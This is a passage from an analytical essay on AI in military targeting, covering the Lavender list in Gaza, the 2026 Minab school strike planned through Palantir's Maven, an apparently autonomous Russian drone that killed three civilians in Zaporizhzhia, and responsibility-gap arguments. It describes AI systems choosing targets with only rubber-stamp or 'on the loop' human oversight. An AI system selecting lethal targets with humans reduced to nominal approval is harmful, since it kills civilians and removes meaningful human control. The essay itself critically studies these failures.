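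About two weeks into the war, officers checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90% were people who belonged to Hamas. The army then gave sweeping approval to adopt the list, without requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. Longreads (2024) quotes a source who said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

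The army also set limits in advance on how many civilians a strike could kill. The sources said it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and more than 100 for a senior commander on several occasions. Like the priority levels in Arkin's prototype, these limits settled much of the proportionality question before anyone looked at a particular house.

Lavender only suggested whom to kill, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Fortune (2024) pointed out that most warnings about AI in war had instead concerned robots that kill by themselves. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover says the army attacked thousands of targets with Lavender's help.

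### What 20 seconds can catch

If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the army had wrongly marked 3,700 people. The true number could be different because the 10% came from a sample. With a sample of 300, for example, the usual margin of error would put the number between about 2,400 and 5,000. The officers also checked only whether someone belonged to Hamas as the army defined it. A clerk they counted as a member might not have been a lawful target, so the number of people the army should not have attacked could be higher.

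Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per target would take about 206 hours. Working eight hours a day, one officer could finish in 26 days and ten officers in three.

Checking that a target was a man could catch only the women whom the software had wrongly marked, since the militants on the list were men. If 1 in 10 of the people wrongly marked were women, the check would remove 370 of the 3,700 mistakes and leave 3,330 men whom the army had no reason to kill. Spending a full minute on the same check would hardly help, since an officer cannot tell from a man's voice or name whether he is a militant.

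### The Israeli denial

The Israeli military rejected this account. It told *The Guardian*, which had seen Abraham's findings before publication, that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Part of the military's account is compatible with what the officers said. An army can have a rule that its officers ignore, and the officers were describing what people did in the first weeks of the war. But the officers and the military contradict each other about what the software did.

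Later reporting has supported what the sources said about the limits on civilian deaths. In December 2024 *The New York Times* described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack that day but said it had followed the law. The figures of 20 seconds and 10% still depend on anonymous officers, and the military has published no data that could be used to check them.

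### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation that draws on officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports at least 156 dead, 26 of them teachers, and Iranian officials have reported more than 175.

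The school was on the target list, and the missiles that hit it were accurate. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. That finding rules out a stray shot at the military base next door. Amnesty International found that guided weapons also struck 12 structures inside the base.

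The school's site was once inside the base, which belongs to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites satellite images showing that a wall was built between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website. Accounts differ on whether it moved into a military building or put up a new one on military land, but either way it had operated openly for years.

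At least one American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which the people who choose targets rely on. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The Free Press Journal cites a *New York Times* report that the people preparing the strike also used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images of that age would date from around 2019, after the commercial image with the soccer pitch. Either the official images were older than reported, or they showed the school and someone did not recognise it.

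### How the target passed through Maven

Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders choose targets and direct operations. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with many other possible targets. Maven listed the site as a recommended target for the first day.

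In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check that each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and the attack hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all helped approve a target. Investigators found that the people involved remained highly confident that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility.

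Some of Centcom's staff expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but said users often come to rely on such tools in ways the contracts don't provide for.

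This is a slightly unusual form of automation bias. The staff at Centcom relied on Maven for a check that, by Palantir's account, nobody had requested. Someone who believes that a system flags old data will take the absence of a warning as evidence that the data are current, so the staff may have grown more confident without good reason.

After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon built up its civilian-harm teams, whose job was to look for civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, which the officials blamed on both the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of the planning. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine, and it would have included mapping the civilians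 in the area.

### The duty to verify

The rule of precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch points out. The UN mission found in September 2026 that the United States had failed in this duty. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

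If "feasible" meant whatever the remaining staff could manage in the time they had, a government could reduce its legal duty by dismissing people or setting an early deadline. A sensible reading must therefore include what the attacker could have arranged, at least when the attacker chose the date.

The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, in the mission's view, the United States went beyond carelessness and acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon officials' account of staff who felt sure of the target. Both could be true if commanders knew their information was old and attacked anyway, or if the mission attributed to the whole government what one analyst had noticed in 2019. The article also reports that the Americans had intelligence placing a senior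 Iranian commander at the site, which is missing from the officials' account.

The Pentagon's own report might settle some of this. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not published it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes a July letter in which more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. London Business News' *‘Shield Trump, abandon Ukraine’* reports that in mid-November Congress was still negotiating a limit on Hegseth's travel spending that would last until the Pentagon said more about the war. News coverage up to 4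 December contained no sign that the Pentagon had released the report.

Almost everything known about the internal process therefore comes from unnamed officials, who may have had their own reasons to blame budget cuts or a contractor's software.

### What approval requires

A person who approves targets exercises judgment only if they have a realistic chance of rejecting a bad one. For that, they need time, independent information, the authority to refuse, and a reason to doubt.

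The time needed to check a target depends on the question. The F-15E crew over Serbia in 1999 recognised a church within seconds, because a steeple is easy to see. Deciding from a man's phone records whether he is a militant takes much longer.

Independent information matters because a reviewer who reads only the faulty record will repeat its mistake, however long they spend on it. Suppose six people each have a 50% chance of noticing that a target is wrong. If each checks a different source, all six will miss the mistake only about 1.6% of the time. If all six read the same database entry, and nothing in it looks odd, they will miss it every time. Their agreement is then as weak a form of evidence as the five launches that Soviet satellites reported in 1983.

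Officers must be able to reject targets in practice as well as on paper. An officer who has to justify rejections but not approvals will learn to approve. If a superior has also demanded a certain number of targets by morning, each rejection creates more work for someone.

To doubt a particular output, an operator needs some idea of how the system goes wrong. Petrov knew his system well enough to doubt a particular alarm. Officers who knew that Lavender was wrong about one person in ten had reason to doubt the list, but they could not tell which names to doubt.

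| Condition | Gaza, according to Abraham's sources | Minab, according to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 20 seconds per person | Hours of preparation cut to minutes |
| Independent information | No duty to look at the raw intelligence | Analyst's note in an unconnected system |
| Authority to refuse | Officers could reject a name | People at several stages could object |
| Reason to doubt | Known error rate, but no sign of which names were wrong | High confidence, and a belief that Maven would flag problems |

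In both cases, people seem to have had the formal authority to refuse. Of the four conditions, this is the easiest to write into a regulation. A later section covers what American doctrine has required since 2026.

An army could test how well its officers catch mistakes when approving targets by adding the locations of known schools and clinics to practice lists and counting how many the officers reject. If they rejected 2 out of 50, they would be catching about 4% of such mistakes.

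### Whether the approver adds anything

Someone who favours full automation can argue that the officers in Gaza added only 206 hours of work and a signature, since the software had already chosen the names and the officers approved nearly all of them. At Minab, a series of people approved a school as a target. On this view, if human approval works this way in a real war, an army could drop it and the only effect would be to save time.

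But people did find mistakes in both cases. The 10% error rate is known only because officers checked a sample of Lavender's names by hand. An analyst noticed the changes at Minab seven years before the strike. These people had time, and they looked at something other than the finished list. The officers who approved the strikes were just as capable of finding mistakes but had much less opportunity to do so.

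An advocate of automation could reply that armies at war never provide that opportunity, so the fair comparison is with people as armies really use them. This reply is strong for missile defence, because nobody can give a Patriot crew another hour, but weaker for a list of houses. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 37,000 names would have taken 18,500 hours, which a hundred officers working ten hours a day could have completed in less than three weeks. The army might have lost some targets by waiting, and some of the survivors might have killed Israelis, but commanders could have chosen to accept that risk.

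Advocates of automation can also argue from the Minab attack that the Americans automated too little, and this is a better argument than the one about signatures. The mistake began with people, who failed to update a database and recorded a warning where nobody would find it. Nothing published so far shows that Maven misread any data. A program that compared the date of each image with the date of the attack could have flagged the site, and one that examined recent commercial images might have detected the soccer pitch.

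That is probably right about checking records, but it doesn't justify removing the approver. The same faulty entry would still have reached the missiles, with one less chance for anyone to stop it.

### Choices about speed and staff

The rival conclusion is that commanders and politicians removed the judgment themselves when they decided how fast to strike and how many people to employ. The arithmetic for Minab supports this. Spending half an hour looking for signs of civilians at each of 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours. Centcom's old team of ten could have finished in a little more than a working week, while the one person left would have needed more than 12 weeks.

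The United States also chose the deadline. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from rushing to answer an attack, especially in an operation that a country chooses to launch. The United States might have lost the advantage of surprise by waiting, but the military had identified the Minab site years earlier, so most of the time available to check it came before the rush.

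Software that prepares targets faster can give people more time to judge them. If preparing a target takes three hours by hand and five minutes with Maven, 1,000 targets take about 83 hours instead of 3,000. Commanders could use the time saved to check each target for nearly three more hours. They could instead use it to attack more targets or attack sooner, which is how the officials describe the final days of February.

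However, slower wars with more staff and less software have produced similar disasters. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, mistaking it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have prevented this still listed the embassy at the address it had left three years earlier. In 1991 the United States mistakenly bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 civilians. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not claim that the missing civilian-harm review would have saved the school, and the reviewers might have trusted the same database as everyone else.

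The choices about speed and staff explain why fewer people were in a position to notice the mistake, but more time and more people would not have been enough unless somebody also connected the analyst's note to the database. This explanation fits Gaza better, if the sources are right, because the army knew about the errors, had people who could find them, and decided that 20 seconds was enough.

### Maven's new checks

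After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new automated functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Maven had not made these checks before, though Centcom's staff had assumed it did. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

Programs that check target lists and remove wrong entries could do a lot of good, because they can go through 1,000 records on the night before an attack without getting tired. Their mistakes would usually do little harm, as with Auto GCAS, the system that automatically steers fighter jets away from the ground, because an analyst could put a wrongly removed naval base back on the list.

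People may check less because the software checks too. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that people working alone would catch half of them, leaving 25. If the software catches 80% first, 10 are left for people to find. Even if they grow careless and catch only one of the 10, the final list has 9 mistakes instead of 25. But if the software catches only 40%, it leaves 30, and the same careless reviewers miss 27, more than if there were no software. With these numbers, the new checks help only if they catch more than about 44% of the mistakes, and Palantir has not published what share they catch.

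The errors such software can catch also depend on which data it can read. A program that looked for contradictions only within the main database would have found none at Minab, because the contradicting note was stored elsewhere. A program that could search every system and recent satellite images would be close to the independent source of information that the approvers lacked.

Even a perfect check of this kind would only have shown the planners that there was a school. If they also had intelligence that a senior commander was there, as the UN mission reported, they would still have had to decide whether to attack, wait for him to leave, or let him go. That decision should have been easy with more than a hundred children inside. It would be harder if he were in an apartment block with an unknown number of people at home, and no amount of cross-checking could determine how many deaths would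 be justified to kill him.

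## The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia and who answers for it

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line, hit the wall of the building next door and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to Ukrainian investigators, people chose the gas station and software chose what to hit there, whereas at Minab people had approved the building that the missiles hit. Some philosophers think that when a machine picks the target, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

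### What the investigators found

*The New York Times* published the main investigation in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out its evidence. The drone was a Molniya, a model Russia produces in large numbers, and it flew in a group of about six. None of them was transmitting radio signals. They carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Inside, investigators found Jetson Orin minicomputers, which the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The Russians had left one of the computers unencrypted. It held images of the terrain that would have helped the drone stay on course, and code that reportedly showed what kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, these included propane tanks.

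The investigators concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where the software looked for something it recognised, probably a propane tank, and steered towards it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building on the way and never reached the tanks.

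The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering at the end. Rzeczpospolita points out that they don't show the drone chose a target, because it could have been following a fixed route. The code is better evidence that the drone chose one, but accounts differ on where the code was found. Meduza writes that the unencrypted computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, whereas The Insider says experts found the computers in the wreckage of other drones. The reporters photographed modules from two drones that failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. The investigators may therefore know more about this type of drone than about the one that killed three people.

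The people who examined the wreckage were on one side of the war. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target (Outlook India, 2026). Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the strike the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians, though in Rzeczpospolita's account she said this would be true only if the findings were confirmed. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, omits that condition.

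Earlier sightings make the Ukrainian account more plausible. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Ukrainian forces shot down similar drones in late June. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that preliminary data linked them to Russia's 50th "Varyag" brigade.

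Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones had already killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. Known civilian deaths from such weapons remain a tiny share of all civilian deaths in Ukraine. UN monitors verified at least 437 in July 2026 alone, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN mission reports highest monthly number of civilian deaths and injuries* (2026).

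### Sparrow's three suspects

Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper "Killer Robots" contains the best-known argument for a responsibility gap. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine should face one when the aircraft does it.

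The programmers built the aircraft to learn from experience and act in ways they could not predict. If they succeeded, they did not control what it did. If they also warned the military that it might attack the wrong people, the military accepted that risk.

The commander ordered the flight but did not choose the target. Sparrow compares her to an officer whose soldier disobeys. The officer is responsible for her orders but not for the soldier's disobedience. An artillery officer can't use this excuse, because a shell has no ability to select its own target.

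Punishing the machine for its choice would make no sense unless it could suffer. A machine that could suffer would probably have a life that mattered morally, and sending it to die in place of a soldier would then be no moral improvement.

Sparrow also holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so an army may not use a weapon that will routinely kill people when nobody is responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, explain that his argument concerns a middle range of autonomy. The user of a simple machine is responsible for what it does, and a machine with all the abilities of a person would be responsible for its own actions. Sparrow thinks a machine between these two could be independent enough to excuse its user but still unable to take the blame.

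### People chose the gas station

The drone in Zaporizhzhia was probably well outside that middle range. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it as a pre-programmed tool whose makers had trained it in virtual reality to track particular objects. People had decided that propane tanks were worth attacking and had sent the drone to a filling station.

Whoever sent the drone cannot excuse himself by saying that the software chose the propane tank. A man who throws a grenade into a café doesn't choose which customers it kills, and nobody thinks this makes him less responsible. The excuse is also weak for the programmers, who had apparently trained the drone to recognise propane tanks.

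The gas station appears to have been targeted deliberately. IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* reports that the regional governor said that day that Russian forces had been attacking the city's gas stations since morning. The fuel company Ukrnafta (2026) says Russian attacks destroyed more than 30 of its stations in the first seven months of the year.

A gas station that supplies military vehicles can be a lawful target, but no published account gives evidence that this one did. Even if it did, the attackers still had to weigh the expected harm to customers and staff against the military gain. They would have had to do the same with a piloted drone, so the software makes little difference to who should answer for the attack.

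Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, warned after the strike that machines were making the decisions to attack. That is a reasonable warning about where the technology is heading, but as an account of the 6 July strike it draws attention away from the person who entered the gas station's location.

Nvidia is a fourth party that might be blamed for the strike. It says it does not sell the computers in Russia and cannot trace every device that a reseller passes on. Ukrainian intelligence has since found one in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that date it to March 2025, after the West had imposed broad export restrictions. This may be a reason to demand stricter checks on resellers, but it doesn't make Nvidia responsible for where a drone flew, which the company had no way to influence.

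### A bus that nobody foresaw

Suppose instead that a commander sends the same drone to search 100 square kilometres for army fuel trucks. It finds a bus with its gas fuel cylinders on the roof. The software classifies the cylinders as a fuel tank, and the drone kills 20 passengers. The commander wanted to hit a lawful target and knew nothing about the bus.

Sparrow's argument is much stronger here, but it depends on why nobody foresaw the strike on the bus. If the developers had seen the drone attack such buses in tests and had told the commander, he took a known risk, even though he had no particular bus in mind. If nobody had tested the drone around civilian vehicles, the people who approved it were careless, and their ignorance is part of what they did wrong.

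A real gap in responsibility appears only if the developers tested the drone thoroughly, the commander had good reason to think the area was free of civilian traffic, and the drone failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Even then, a commander who sends out another drone after learning about the bus cannot claim that a second such strike was unforeseeable.

But he may not learn about it. A drone without an antenna can't report what it hit, so the army that launched it might find out only from the enemy's news. Leaving out the radio makes the drone harder to detect and jam, but it also removes the easiest way to discover mistakes. An army that makes this choice has to find another way to discover them, or it will be partly responsible for not knowing.

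### What a criminal court would have to prove

According to IRTAFAX, Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case over the attacks of 6 July for violating the laws and customs of war, combined with intentional killing. Ukrinform's *Drone attack on Zaporizhzhia kills two, wounds seven* (2026) reports that they had also opened a war crime investigation after a drone attack on the city two weeks earlier. Investigators in such cases look for the people who planned and ordered the attack, whether a person or software steered the drone in its last seconds.

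The International Criminal Court can also try crimes committed in Ukraine. Under the general rule in Article 30 of its treaty, the Rome Statute, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, they must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted this awareness as near certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is normally not enough.

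This would not prevent a prosecution over the gas station. The statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object, even if the attack fails. If prosecutors proved that the operators knew the station was civilian and sent the drone anyway, it would not matter that software picked the tank or that the drone missed. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, so it has been willing to treat a campaign against civilian infrastructure as a crime by the people who ran it.

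A conviction over the bus would be much harder to win. Suppose tests had shown that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle on 1 flight in 20. A commander who sends one drone can hardly know that it will hit a civilian vehicle, because the chance is only 5%. If he sends 100, the chance that at least one will do so is over 99%, but prosecutors would have to persuade the judges to treat the 100 flights as a single attack. Even then, because knowing that some civilians will die is different from aiming at them, prosecutors would probably have to show that he knew the harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military gain.

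The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard when it convicted a Bosnian Serb general over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, holding that recklessness could be enough. Applying that standard to autonomous weapons would make more of the bus cases punishable. It would also expose commanders to prison for risks they take with ordinary artillery, so states that fight wars have a reason to resist it.

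Article 28 of the statute makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent. Defenders of autonomous weapons often say that commanders can answer for their machines in the same way, but the article applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one because it has no intent. If the operators who attacked the gas station committed a crime, their superiors could answer for allowing it. But if a drone hits a bus and none of the soldiers involved committed a crime, Article 28 does not make their commander responsible. Governments could extend the rule to machines, but have not.

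### Making the state pay

A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of the law of war and owes reparation for them. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first, as in the UN mission's finding against the United States over Minab. If Russian forces attacked a civilian gas station, Russia owes compensation, whether a person or software chose the propane tank. It would also owe compensation for the bus if its forces had failed to take feasible precautions, such as testing the drone around civilian traffic.

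The Council of Europe set up a register in 2023 where Ukrainians can record their losses, but the register does not pay compensation.

The law also leaves a gap, because states generally owe nothing for civilian deaths that their forces cause lawfully. If an army took every reasonable precaution and its drone hit the bus through a freak failure, the army may not have violated the law, and the families would then have no claim.

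The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed filling this gap with "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which someone must pay compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. In 2016 she argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even when no one acted with criminal intent. In 2022 she proposed a broader system, in which states would pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. That system would cover the freak failure, and the families would not have to prove what went wrong inside a computer destroyed in the explosion.

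It might also make such failures rarer. Suppose that $10 million of extra testing would prevent 40 civilian deaths. A state that had to pay $500,000 for each death would avoid $20 million in payments by testing. If it had to pay only $5,000, it would avoid $200,000, far less than the tests cost. The effect therefore depends on the amount, and a rich state might treat even a high one as the price of killing civilians. Crootof intends war torts to complement criminal trials, so a commander who deliberately attacked a gas station could still go to prison.

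### Whether the gap is real

Simpson and Müller use one of Sparrow's own comparisons to deny that his gap exists for weapons. Sparrow likened the robots to child soldiers, who are also too independent to be mere tools but not competent enough to be fully responsible. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who can't be trusted with it is itself wrong, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver go off alone, even one who is nearly competent.

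This is a good answer when the commander has reason to distrust the weapon. It doesn't cover a freak failure, where Simpson and Müller accept a smaller gap. They compare the weapon to a bridge built to withstand everything except a flood expected once in 300 years. If such a flood comes and people die, nobody is to blame, because making the bridge stronger would have been a poor use of resources. In the same way, it might be permissible to use a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants. If regulators, engineers and commanders had all done their jobs, nobody would be to blame for that attack. Someone might still owe compensation, as the maker of a useful drug might for a rare side effect, which is close to what Crootof proposes.

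Simpson and Müller argue that such errors are tolerable only if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows. They do not think a lower death toll is enough by itself, and they explain why using the example of a population of 20 million people, each of whom starts with the same small risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
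|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more people than E, but a million people face five times their original risk so that others can be safer. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think using reliable robots would resemble G, because the attacking country's soldiers would face no risk and civilians on the other side would face less than before.

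Whether it would resemble G depends on how often the army attacks. If soldiers carry out 100 attacks, each with a 10% chance of killing one civilian, about 10 civilians die. If drones halve the risk but are cheap enough for the army to carry out 300 attacks, about 15 die. The civilians would then be in the same position as the unlucky million under policy F. This is a serious possibility when the computer costs a few hundred dollars.

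A single strike can't show whether a weapon is reliable enough. A drone that picks a wrong target 1% of the time has almost a 10% chance of doing so at least once in ten strikes. To judge its reliability, the passengers' families would need the Russian army's records of all its strikes, which they are unlikely to get.

In "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019), Johannes Himmelreich denies the gap for a different reason. He argues that Sparrow is wrong to assume that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, because being in command is a form of control even for someone who does not decide every detail. The commander could have saved the passengers by keeping the drone on the ground.

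This removes one obstacle to blaming the commander, but blame requires more than control. The driver of the bus could also have prevented the deaths, by calling in sick that morning. The commander differs because he should have known that sending out an armed machine might kill somebody. If the commander had taken every reasonable precaution and the failure was still a complete surprise, Himmelreich's argument would show only that he could have prevented the deaths, not that he did anything wrong.

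In "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022), John Danaher accepts that machines create responsibility gaps and argues that people should sometimes welcome them. Some choices, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, will wrong somebody either way, and the people who make them can suffer for years. Leaving such a choice to a machine might spare them that suffering, as long as nobody insists on finding a person to blame.

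That arrangement is appealing for a hospital, where the patients might have agreed to it in advance. It is less appealing in war, because the passengers on the bus never agreed to it, and it benefits the attackers while leaving the victims' families with no one to blame.

Danaher had earlier warned that when a robot kills someone, people will still want a culprit to punish and may pick a person who does not deserve it.

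### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. She had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, but a built-in delay held back the brakes for another second. Uber had added the delay to prevent needless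 braking. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor safety planning, weak supervision of its drivers, and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez, the driver, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

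The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology and the company that made it by taking the blame.

The term only partly fits Vasquez. The board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so she had some control, and she gave it up to look at her phone. But Uber had given her the kind of uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge warned people do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed. It seems fair that she answered for her part, but it is harder to see why she was the only one who did.

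A better example of a moral crumple zone is the officer an Army board wanted to reprimand after a Patriot battery shot down an American jet in 2003. His mistake was small, and much of the danger came from software and training that other people had failed to fix.

### Punishment and control

Whether a court can punish someone and whether that person had enough control to deserve it are separate questions, and the answers often differ.

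| Case | Did someone have enough control to deserve blame? | Could a court punish that person? |
|---|---|---|
| Gas station, if it was a civilian target | Yes, whoever chose it | Yes in law, but someone would have to identify and arrest them |
| Bus, known fault | Yes, the commander | Doubtful, because he took a risk without intending the deaths |
| Bus, no testing | Yes, those who approved the drone | Probably not for a war crime |
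| Bus, freak failure after good tests | No | No, though a war tort would make the state pay |
| Tempe | Yes, the driver in part and Uber's managers in part | A court convicted only the driver |

The law is too lenient in the two cases where people were careless or reckless about the bus, and a crime of recklessly using an autonomous weapon would help. If a government instead made commanders criminally liable for every death, it would also punish a commander who had done everything right.

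An army could make sure there is always somebody to punish by having an officer sign for each drone. Arkin's responsibility adviser works roughly like this: the operator types their name to accept responsibility before the mission. But a signature alone gives the officer no more control over the drone, and it could turn them into the crumple zone that Elish describes.

His position would be different if he also received the test results, could refuse to launch, and decided where and for how long the drone would search. An officer who limits the search to one square kilometre for ten minutes can get a fairly good idea from recent pictures of what the drone will find, but one who sends it across 100 square kilometres for an afternoon can't. Such requirements are part of what people mean by meaningful human control. If the officer with the smaller area ignored a bus station in the pictures,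 it would be fair to blame him for the strike on the bus.

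## What governments mean by human judgment over weapons

An officer who decides where and for how long a drone may search has some control over what it hits, even if nobody approves the final attack. Governments disagree about whether that is enough control. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and diplomats in Geneva spent three years arguing over a similar phrase. Both phrases would allow a weapon to choose its own targets, without specifying how much a person must know or do beforehand.

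### The American directive

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

This requirement concerns the weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it even if a particular commander judges badly. American diplomats explained in 2018 that human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not mean manual control. A commander who sends a tank-hunting drone over a certain valley may therefore have exercised enough judgment to cover whatever it attacks there.

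The diplomats also called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons. People can exercise less judgment over a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile than over a strike planned for next week. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes it hard to show that any given weapon is used with too little human judgment.

The directive's procedures are firmer. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces receive it. Some supervised defences are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an emergency. The weapon must also finish its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or request instructions.

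### When the software starts the attack

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to fire at. It did not publish the new version, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The person's role would change from approving actions ("in the loop") to supervising them ("on the loop").

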